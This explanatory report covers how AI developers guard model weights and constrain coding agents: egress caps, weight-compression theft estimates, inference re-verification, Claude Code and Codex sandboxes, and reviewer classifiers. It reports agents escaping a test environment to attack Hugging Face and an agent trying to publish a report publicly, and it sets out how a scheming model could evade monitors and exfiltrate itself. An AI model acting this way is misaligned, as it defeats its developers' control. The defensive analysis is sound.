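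Anthropic also weakened its promise about states. In 2023 it said that under ASL-3 security, states would be unable to steal weights "without significant expense". Version 2.2 excluded state operations aimed specifically at the company, on the grounds that a model at this level would add little to what such attackers can already do.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would still delete the weights of a model that needed ASL-3 security if it could not provide that security, even through temporary measures such as an isolated network. It expected to do this rarely, if ever. Deleting a model that its developer no longer wants to exist goes further than ending customers' access, because it leaves nothing for a thief or the model itself to copy, provided that the company finds every checkpoint.

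### What Anthropic commits to in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. It explained that language models had been little more than chat interfaces in 2023 and could now run code and take a series of actions by themselves. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe.

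Anthropic's firm commitment on weights is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It may replace individual measures with others that are at least as robust. Stronger security, roughly at RAND's SL4, is only an industry recommendation. It covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons and models that could automate large teams of researchers. Version 2.2 would have required protection against theft by states for a model that dramatically accelerated AI development, so Anthropic has turned a requirement into a recommendation for the models whose weights would be most valuable.

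There are exceptions. If Anthropic has a model capable of automating its research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it promises to match those measures. Judging whether either condition is met requires knowing what other companies are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information.

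In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, considers it better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises it would not follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023.

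The 2026 policy gives more attention to the model itself as a threat than version 2.2 did. One of its risk categories covers misaligned systems, whose goals differ from their developer's, when people rely on them heavily and they have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic commits to describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. The first report, from February 2026, assessed how much catastrophic risk Anthropic's systems pose, given their abilities and the company's safeguards.

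In the same month the company published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had concluded that this model could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but it had written in the system cards released with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage from its models to be very low but not negligible. That judgement rests on monitoring and on tests of the models' behaviour, so a mistake in the tests would affect it even if the weights were perfectly secure.

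By January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The 2025 insider rules did not cover AI insiders. Monitoring can also detect an agent misusing access it legitimately has. But it has the same weakness as code review by Claude if the AI that reads the records is closely related to the AI that produced them.

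Outside checks on these measures are limited. Anthropic will commission a yearly review of whether it followed the policy's procedures, but not of whether its protections work. It must get a full external review of a Risk Report only if the trust that oversees the company asks for one, or if the report covers a model capable of automating the company's research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic also says it cannot guarantee how effective its protections will be against future attackers.

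In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, a stronger form of protection, were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of completed and revised safety targets. It said it planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. The prototypes lacked matching physical security, which the company had put aside in favor of other work.

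A second project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production service, and the company began signing all its internal token traffic. This has so far revealed one rare, harmless fault. The check is meant to detect whether an attacker has secretly altered or replaced a model. It would also help detect whether a model had tampered with its successor's weights after training. It would not detect misbehavior by a model running on its original weights, because every output would come from the correct file.

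Anthropic also aims to strengthen many smaller parts of its security by July 2027. But it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. If so, the models with the most access to the company's systems could arrive before the improvements are complete.

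## Limits on outgoing data from the servers that hold a model

Most of the measures described so far are meant to keep intruders, and sometimes models, away from the weight files. Egress limits, which cap outgoing data, matter once those measures have failed. They rely on the size of the files, since a thief can send a stolen password in a fraction of a second but needs much longer to send terabytes of weights.

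Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed setting an especially strict limit, low enough that an attacker who had completely taken over the inference servers still could not get the weights out, but high enough that customers continued to receive answers. Greenblatt considered such a limit relatively simple to enforce. Even if it proved impractical, an attacker would need a substantial share of the outgoing bandwidth, which would make theft harder. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, noted that weights can leave a data centre only physically, for example on a hard drive, or through its internet connection, so if physical security is perfect, they can leave only through the connection.

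### How long a copy takes

The time depends on three quantities:

time to copy = size of the weights / (compression factor × unnoticed rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. The unnoticed rate is how much data can leave per second without anyone stopping it.

A model with a trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up 1 terabyte (TB) if each weight is stored in one byte. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying the file takes about 116 days. If a thief can compress it sixteenfold, copying takes about 7 days.

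The developer has most control over the rate at which data leaves the servers. It can monitor traffic and stop transfers that look suspicious, or it can install equipment that physically cannot send data faster than a set limit. The draft SL5 standard calls for both but relies on the equipment. Thiergart and colleagues propose that each company set its limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

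The delay needed depends on what happens in the meantime. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can intervene, leaks that last days or weeks and give security staff a chance to respond, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. An old model is worth little to a competitor, but if the model is copying itself, even an old copy running elsewhere would be outside the developer's control.

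### Answers can take up more room than the weights

Now suppose that customers of the same model receive a trillion tokens a day, at two bytes each. The service sends out 2 TB daily, twice the size of the model. A cap on total traffic alone has to allow that much data, whether it consists of answers or stolen weights, so a thief who used the whole connection could copy the model in 12 hours without exceeding the cap. Customers would notice that their answers had stopped, but the thief could copy the model more slowly. The 100 kilobytes a second in the first example is less than half of one per cent of this traffic, and ordinary changes in demand could easily hide it.

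The method therefore works only if a service doesn't send out far more data than its model contains. According to a reply in the comments on Greenblatt's post, a core assumption is that the two are of comparable size, which is reasonably likely for a company's most capable model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that a service like GPT-4 would send out about 3 TB a day if 100 million users each received ten pages of text, compared with 3.6 TB for the weights. If each user also received one image a day, the traffic would be about fifty times as large.

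A small, cheap model with many customers is therefore hard to protect with a cap, while a very large model that only the developer's staff use is the easiest to protect. If 5,000 employees each received a million tokens a day from the 1 TB model, the total would be 10 gigabytes (GB) a day, and sending out an uncompressed copy would take 100 days even if it used the entire allowance. The cap is most practical inside the company, where a model also has the most opportunity to copy itself. The company would need to keep the machines on which its agents work inside the protected network, because otherwise it would have to raise the cap to allow for the agents' traffic.

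A developer can also inspect the content of outgoing messages. Simple filters look for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of numbers. Karvonen's perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how surprising a message is, since ordinary answers are fairly predictable and raw weights are not. Both kinds of filter need little computing power, but they can miss steganography, in which data is hidden in text that reads naturally.

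### How small a stolen file can be

Developers already compress models by a factor of up to about four to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed model to work well immediately. A thief can compress a model further and repair the extra damage later with more training. Brown and colleagues measured how much smaller this can make the file.

The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They then repaired the compressed copy by training it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of the amount used to train the original. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the original scored 56.5 per cent and the repaired copy 54.9 per cent. A copy compressed to the same level with a leading method designed for running models scored 23.5 per cent, about as well as guessing. A model with random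 weights scored 25.6 per cent after the same training, so the repaired copy's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold. The model in the first example already uses 8 bits per weight, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would make it only about seven times smaller, and copying it would take about 17 days instead of 7.

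It is less clear how well this works for larger models. Compressing Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, to about 1.5 bits per weight cut its score from 70.5 per cent to 48.5 per cent, though it received only 50 million tokens of repair training. At 3 bits per weight it scored 65.5 per cent. Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B might allow 160-fold compression, but they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not how well the model performed. By that measure, larger models seemed easier to compress. If the pattern holds for the far larger models that companies now sell, caps on outgoing data based on the full file size would be much too high.

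The researchers also estimated how long a theft from a service like GPT-4 would take. They assumed that the thief already controls the inference server, can send data to up to 0.2 per cent of daily users and can hide it in a tenth of what those users receive. They also assumed 32-fold compression, a level at which the small Qwen model lost about eight points on MMLU. Their figures give these times:

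| What each user receives in a day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| Text and one image | About 4 months | Under 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | About 6 days | Under 5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | Under 4 hours | About 7 minutes |

Compression also improves a thief's chances of finishing before anyone notices. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. At that rate, the thief's chance of success in the text-only case is about 0.25 per cent without compression and 83 per cent with it. The 0.1 per cent figure is a guess, and the calculation does not reflect that a busier thief should be easier to detect.

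In the table, images, speech and video increase outgoing traffic more than compression shrinks the weight file. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble the final output for users. The language model's servers then need to send only text, so the developer can set a much lower cap on their outgoing data.

### Three changes to the weights

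Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter a model's weights. One makes the weights harder to compress. Compression exploits patterns, so the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for a further 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations among its weights. This made the weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. If the compressed file became a tenth larger, copying it out would take about eight days instead of seven.

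Another defence, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, changes the weights at regular intervals. Weights can change in certain ways without affecting the model's answers, so the server can keep switching between equivalent versions. Pieces stolen at different times should not fit together. But the researchers found that an attacker could largely undo the changes, and in a test on a single layer this took little computing power. Although recovering a whole model at once was much harder, they concluded that the defence was not sufficient by itself.

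They were most positive about a forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where the developer loaded that copy. Adding one to a single layer took a tenth of a second on one chip. The full signature was still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but repairing the compressed Qwen model took a billion. The paper reports no test of whether the watermark survives heavy compression or a deliberate attempt to remove it.

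A watermark helps only if investigators later find the stolen model and can read its weights, and it doesn't slow the copying. If a model had copied itself out, the watermark could show which server it came from, so the developer could close that route and look for other copies that had left the same way.

### Running the answers again

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, whose authors include a member of Anthropic's staff, proposes a way to limit how much data a thief can hide in ordinary answers. For each position in an answer, the model gives every token a probability, and the server uses random numbers to pick one. A thief who controls the server could hide a message in those choices. But the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a second computer with the same model, request and seed can repeat the choices.

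The system works in three steps:

1. A gateway between the inference server and the customers records every request, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server draws a random sample of the records and repeats the computation with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Security staff investigate if the recorded answers differ too much from what the trusted copy would have produced.

Checking an answer takes less server time than writing it, because a server has to write an answer one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass, typically with 3 to 10 times the throughput.

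Honest answers do not always match exactly. Chips round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. The resulting tiny differences occasionally change which token is chosen. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 per cent of the points in the texts, only one next token appeared. On their own equipment, with a different model, the figure was 99.8 per cent. The verification server therefore has to accept any token that ordinary rounding differences could plausibly have produced.

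The researchers used this to calculate the most data a thief could hide. If the server accepts only one token at a position, the thief can send no information there. If it accepts two, the choice between them can carry one bit. Without any check, the thief can choose from the whole vocabulary, which gives about 16 bits. Adding up the bits for every position gives the maximum, whatever method the thief uses.

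They tested the check on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most a thief could send was below 0.5 per cent of what they could send without the check, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Stealing a 1 TB model through a service that sends out about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

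In the example service with 2 TB of daily traffic, 0.5 per cent is 10 GB a day, so copying the 1 TB file would take 100 days. If the thief compressed the file sixteenfold, copying it would still take about 6 days, compared with 45 minutes without the check.

The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10^-2, or 1 in 100, but its list of contributions gives 10^-2 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. If the example service checked all its trillion daily tokens, it would wrongly flag up to 10 billion at the higher rate and 100 million at the lower. Staff could not examine that many individually, so the developer has to combine the results by user, by machine or over time. The researchers leave this choice open because a thief could spread the data in many ways.

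A developer can catch a persistent leak without checking every message. If 1 per cent of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. These figures do not account for the chance that the software fails to recognise such messages.

The check does not stop anything by itself, but the researchers suggest that a developer could hold back an answer that fails and generate a new one, or slow down the accounts and machines with the most suspicious tokens. To hold back answers, the developer would have to check each one before sending it, which costs more than checking a sample afterwards.

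The calculated maximum holds only if an intruder cannot alter the records, predict which answers the server will sample or take over the verification server. The researchers propose using several verification servers, run by separate teams in isolated environments. This would also help against an AI agent, unless agents running on the same model maintain all the servers.

The method has a more basic limit as a safeguard against loss of control. It detects a server that has altered the model's answers but, according to a footnote, does not help if the model reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour. If an agent opened the weight file with a tool and wrote parts of it into its answers, the trusted copy would produce the same answers from the same records, and the check would not detect the leak. The developer would then have to rely on content filters, the cap on total traffic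 and, above all, keeping the file away from its agents. Anthropic's prototype for checking the source of its models' outputs has a similar limit.

### Sending less text out

Developers can also slow a thief by compressing the answers they send to customers, because they can then lower the cap on outgoing data for everyone. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) studied how much these answers could be compressed.

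Text is easy to compress when the sender and receiver have the same language model. The model predicts each next token, and the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the predictions. In tests on real chatbot conversations, the open-weight model Mistral-7B reduced text to 18 per cent of its original size. Adding small modules trained on particular topics reduced this to 9 per cent. In both cases, the receiver recovers the exact text.

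Text can be compressed further if its wording is allowed to change. The researchers asked Claude Opus to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the result. The text shrank to 3.9 per cent of its original size, or 3.4 per cent if they generated ten rewrites and kept the one that compressed smallest. Selecting rewrites this way made little difference to accuracy.

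The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes/no questions about its solution. The larger Opus answers them, and Haiku uses the answers to revise its work. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the server that holds Opus, because Opus's side can run its own copy of Haiku to reproduce the questions. Those ten bits are between 0.06 and 0.4 per cent of the data in a full answer from Opus.

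With Opus answering its questions, Haiku solved some of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku previously could not: 23 to 72 per cent in the easier sets and 7 to 38 per cent in the harder ones. Haiku could make much of this improvement without Opus. When it answered its own questions, it solved 19 per cent of the primary-school mathematics problems, compared with 23 per cent with Opus's help. On a set of short programming tasks, it solved 36 per cent alone and 38 per cent with help, and on one mathematics competition it did better alone. Opus also had access to the correct solutions when it answered, which it would not have in normal use. The researchers did not test the method on tasks without a clear right answer, such as giving advice.

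For the example service, which has 2 TB of daily traffic, these ratios would allow the following caps. The times are the shortest possible, because they assume that the thief takes the entire allowance and customers get nothing.

| How answers leave the server | Cap per day | Time to copy 1 TB | Time if the thief compresses it 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 TB | 12 hours | 45 minutes |
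| Compressed, exact text (9%) | 180 GB | About 6 days | About 8 hours |
| Rewritten and compressed (3.4%) | 68 GB | About 15 days | About 22 hours |
| Ten yes/no answers (0.1%) | 2 GB | 500 days | About 31 days |

Compressing the exact text is the most attractive option for a public service because customers receive the same answers as before, but it is not enough by itself against a thief who also compresses the weights. Yes/no answers leave a wide safety margin even against such a thief, but the customer receives a response written by Haiku, which is often much worse than what Opus would have written.

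Rinberg and colleagues propose a layered design. The most capable model has the strictest cap on outgoing data and sends out only yes/no answers, while a less capable model outside that cap writes the full text. The layers may add no protection if the developer considers the less capable model dangerous too.

Compression also poses an engineering problem because the sender and receiver must get exactly the same output from their copies of the small model. The rounding differences that complicate verification can make those outputs differ, which can leave a compressed message unreadable.

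The SL5 draft suggests simpler ways to send less data. A company can remove the model's reasoning text before an answer leaves the protected area, or combine many results into a summary. It can also let its best model write only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out. Systems that need large amounts of the model's output can move inside the protected area, so their data doesn't have to cross the boundary. These measures suit a company that uses a model for its own research, because changing how its staff work is easier than changing what millions of customers expect.

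### Anthropic's preliminary limits

Anthropic described the limits on outgoing data in its ASL-3 Security Standard as preliminary and experimental when it announced them in May 2025. The company's security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

Anthropic did not publish the cap, the normal traffic of its service or the size of its models, so outsiders cannot apply the formula to its limits. The company did not claim that the limits were already low enough, but it expected that "over time" it would become very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

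Anthropic says that setting the limits had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. A company needs to know its normal traffic to choose a cap and to recognise a transfer that shouldn't be there.

Anthropic also wrote that it might eventually have to restrict its weights and other key assets to air-gapped networks. It regards egress limits as a step in that direction. As a company lowers its cap on outgoing data, it learns which work needs a connection. It would still have to keep a limited channel open for any model it sells access to.

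### What the limits depend on

The calculations above hold only if the developer counts every system from which the weights could be copied. Weights may also be in backups, on machines where engineers adapt models, and at cloud companies that run them for customers. If a model runs at ten sites with separate caps, a thief with access to all of them can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in a tenth of the time. Encrypted backups need particular care because a thief could copy one from a less well-guarded system and would then need only the key, which is far too small for any cap to stop.

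The equipment that counts the data must also be beyond the model's control. A limit set in ordinary software is only as secure as the accounts that can change it, and companies increasingly let agents configure and repair their systems. An agent with the right permissions might raise the limit for a legitimate reason, such as a backlog of customer requests, and leave it raised. A hardware limit that someone has to adjust by hand avoids this problem, but the company then has to send staff to change it whenever demand grows.

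Someone also has to act on the alerts. A cap that stretches a theft over 116 days gives the developer that long to find it, but the thief will finish if nobody looks. Alerts have gone unheeded before, in July 2026, when agents got out of a test environment. Blocking suspicious transfers automatically would reduce the dependence on staff, but each false alarm would then interrupt the service.

A network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. A model cannot do this itself, but it might persuade or pay an employee to do it. The SL5 draft's rule that large transfers travel on physical media makes such theft harder to prevent, because staff will sometimes have a legitimate reason to leave with a disk. Guards would have to check what is on the disk and who approved the transfer.

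## Sandboxes and restricted access for assistants in use: Claude Code, Codex and limited releases

Limits on outgoing data protect the servers that hold a model, but a programming assistant usually acts on another machine, often its user's own computer, which may contain passwords, private documents and unrelated work. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come with sandboxes that limit what the assistant can do there. The sandboxes are mainly meant to protect users from mistakes and from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an agent will follow them. But the operating system enforces the limits whatever the model is trying to do, so they also apply to a model that acts against its developer.

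Each sandbox works with an approval policy. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox sets technical boundaries and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing one.

### Fixing a bug, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to find out why an online shop miscalculates a discount, and to repair the fault.

The programmer starts the assistant in the folder that holds the shop's code. Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex also checks whether the folder is under version control, which would let the programmer restore earlier versions of the files. If it is, Codex recommends a mode that lets the agent edit files. Otherwise, it recommends a read-only mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. The rest of this example assumes the programmer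 has done so.

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords. Users of Claude Code and Codex can block particular files. OpenAI's *Permissions*, for instance, shows how to let an agent edit a project but not read the files that hold the project's secret keys.

Next the agent changes the faulty line. Both sandboxes let it write only to the working folder, temporary folders and any others the user has added. Some files in the working folder stay locked, including the assistant's own settings. An agent that could edit these files might give itself wider permissions, or add a program that the assistant would later run outside the sandbox.

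The agent then runs the shop's tests, and every program the tests start has the same limits. One test needs a software library that the agent must download. Codex has no network access by default, so it asks for approval. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy server, which runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. The proxy's list of allowed websites is empty at first. When a command needs a new website, the programmer can approve the site for the current session or permanently.

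The agent needs a key to upload the repair to the company's code store. Claude Code has no built-in list of keys to protect, so the programmer has to name each one. The programmer can hide a key completely or give the agent a placeholder that the proxy later replaces with the real key, as in OpenAI's hosted environment. Codex's cloud version makes secret keys available while it prepares the environment, then removes them before the agent starts work.

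Some programs fail inside a sandbox, and Claude Code may then propose rerunning the command outside it. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. Users can turn this exception off.

| | Claude Code on the user's computer | Codex on the user's computer | Codex in OpenAI's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at the start | Off | On | Always in a container |
| Where commands can write | Working and temporary folders, once the sandbox is on | Working and temporary folders | Inside the container |
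| Network | No sites until someone approves them, once the sandbox is on | Off | Off once setup has finished |
| Secret keys | Readable unless the user lists them | The user can block the files | Removed before the agent starts |

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Preventing an agent from changing anything outside one folder doesn't stop it from reading a password file and sending the contents away if it can reach any website.

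An agent that can reach only approved websites but can write files anywhere on the computer can get around the network limit. It could alter a program that the computer later runs outside the sandbox, with full network access. Anthropic warns users who loosen either the file limit or the network limit to check that this does not undo the other.

Even with both in place, gaps remain. Claude Code's proxy normally checks the name of a destination without reading the encrypted traffic, so it can't detect a stolen key in a message to an approved site. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, the typed instructions that start programs. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow separate permission rules, so blocking a password file in the sandbox settings doesn't stop the built-in reading tool from opening it.

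### Operating-system rules, containers and cloud machines

The standard sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex are rules that the computer's operating system applies to chosen programs. They use Seatbelt, part of macOS, on Apple computers and bubblewrap on Linux. Codex also has a sandbox for Windows, but Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed there unless the user installs a Linux system within Windows. These rules let an agent work directly on the user's files, but the agent shares an operating system with everything else on the machine.

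Users can instead run the whole assistant in a container or, for stronger separation, a virtual machine. For Claude Code, this confines the built-in tools as well as shell commands. Anything the user puts inside is still exposed. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project can take anything there, including the user's Codex login.

In the cloud version of Codex, the agent works in a container that OpenAI manages and cannot reach the user's computer. If the agent got out of control, OpenAI could shut down the container and so end any programs the agent had started, which it could not do on a user's computer. The documentation doesn't discuss this advantage. But the agent also works on OpenAI's infrastructure, so the barriers between its container and the company's other systems matter more.

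### How users switch the limits off

Users can turn off nearly all of these protections. One Codex option disables both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI labels it "not recommended" and accepts "yolo" as another name for it. Users who only want to avoid the prompts can turn them off and keep the sandbox.

In Claude Code, the sandbox and approval prompts are harder to separate. Its bypass mode is meant to skip approval prompts, but it also lets commands that fail in the sandbox run again outside it without approval. Sandboxed commands can also reach websites that are not on the allowlist, unless the user or an administrator has locked the list. Anthropic notes that rules forbidding a particular tool still apply in this mode.

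Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing. Users can set Claude Code to refuse to start instead. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI has tightened the Codex sandbox on Linux and Windows, so it now blocks forbidden folders in cases where it used to let commands through. OpenAI also removed a shortcut that many people had used in scripts to run the agent automatically. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users have to enable full access in the settings before they can select it, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide.

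Employers can require their staff to use the sandbox and set other limits that staff cannot change. Individual customers decide for themselves whether to use it. That is reasonable for protecting their own files, but it makes the sandbox a weak safeguard against loss of control, because the developer cannot count on customers keeping any particular limit in place.

### People who approve without reading

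Approval prompts only work if someone reads them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they read closely.

Many users set up the agent so that it does not ask them for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and many of these rules allow almost anything. For example, a rule that approves every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any program it writes in Python. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions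 without synchronous human oversight*, report that "a sizable minority" of internal users at OpenAI had such a rule, and that one person had approved in advance any command that started Codex with no limits.

Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

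Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have raised that share by less than one percentage point.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than programmers at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it was about to make the automatic reviewer the default. Still, the artificial setting alone can't easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, since the setting was the same throughout.

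### A second model as reviewer

Both companies now offer a second model that reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. It sends each tool call to a classifier, which blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

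Codex's reviewer, called auto-review, has a narrower task. It examines only requests to leave the sandbox or to take other actions that already need approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the process:

1. The agent works inside the sandbox until it needs something outside, then submits a request.
2. The reviewer reads the request, the user's messages and a record of what the agent has done. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning.
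3. If the reviewer approves, the action goes ahead. If not, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method or ask the user, without pursuing the same result by a workaround.
4. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, people would have had to review all 720 requests.

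In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of actions in which an overeager agent moved data it shouldn't have, weakened security or did something irreversible. It refused 99.3 per cent of actions that resulted from prompt injection and would have run hostile code, leaked secrets or uploaded data. The rate fell to 90.2 per cent when deletions and data tampering were included, though the researchers considered many of the missed cases too minor to refuse.

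Anthropic had outsiders attack its classifier. Apollo Research wrote synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. Across those attacks and another set that Anthropic had not seen, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. This is weak evidence that auto mode has the better reviewer, because the Claude models resisted almost as well in bypass mode, where only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded, leaving auto mode very little to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03 per cent succeeded, which suggests that auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic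 commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

These figures concern mistakes and attacks by outsiders. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review should not be understood as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage within the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. Anthropic's classifier checks more of the agent's actions, but it too can judge only what an action appears to do. The sandbox is more dependable than review against a deceptive model, because it blocks forbidden destinations whatever reason the model gives. Letting an agent ask a reviewer for exceptions removes some of that advantage.

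### What OpenAI tested after the July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure what the models could do. Afterwards it investigated whether those safeguards would have made a difference.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a new evaluation of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. It compared runs using the short, general instructions that OpenAI gives research models with runs using the instructions and harness of the production version of Codex, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments with the production setup, the tendency to attack "can drop to less than one-percent relative to baseline". If a model had attacked in half of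 the baseline runs, it would have attacked in fewer than one in 200 with the production setup. OpenAI gives neither the baseline rate nor the number of runs, and "can" suggests that the result varied between conditions. The report also gives a reduction of more than a hundredfold for the ChatGPT harness.

OpenAI also ran auto-review on records of the agents' behaviour in the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined.

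OpenAI tested its own product in both cases, after an incident that had damaged its reputation for safety, and called the experiments preliminary. It wrote in a heading that its production safeguards "would have detected" the incident, but the evidence is less conclusive than that wording implies. An outside group would need to repeat the tests before anyone could rely on the numbers.

The two results also have different limits. Instructions change what a model tends to do but not its abilities, so a model that ignored them would be just as dangerous as before. Auto-review can block an action, but OpenAI applied it to records of past events. In live use, the agents would have received the refusals and could have tried other routes, as agents in Codex often do, though repeated refusals would have stopped an agent's turn. Much would also have depended on the sandbox settings, because auto-review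 does not examine actions that the settings already permit, and the July agents got out through a service they were permitted to use.

### Choosing who may use a model

Developers also limit who can use some models. Anthropic has offered Claude Mythos to selected organisations. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The public version refuses advanced requests about attacking computer systems. Only a small group of testers would receive the model's full abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

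Such limits make deliberate misuse harder. A criminal has to obtain an account at an approved organisation or get past the filters on the public version. A developer with a few dozen customers can also check how each one runs its agents, and can withdraw the model more easily because fewer people depend on it.

But a customer list only restricts who can give a model instructions, and the model has the same abilities wherever it runs. An approved customer can turn off the sandbox as easily as anyone else unless the developer's terms forbid it. Prompt injection weakens even the control over who gives instructions, since an outsider who plants text on a web page may be able to direct an approved customer's agent without an account. Similarly, the filters on the public version of Astra block certain requests and answers, but the abilities remain in the weights.

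Restricting a model's release does little to control how the model itself behaves, as the July break-in showed. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never intended to release. OpenAI's own staff had asked that model to solve a set of test problems.

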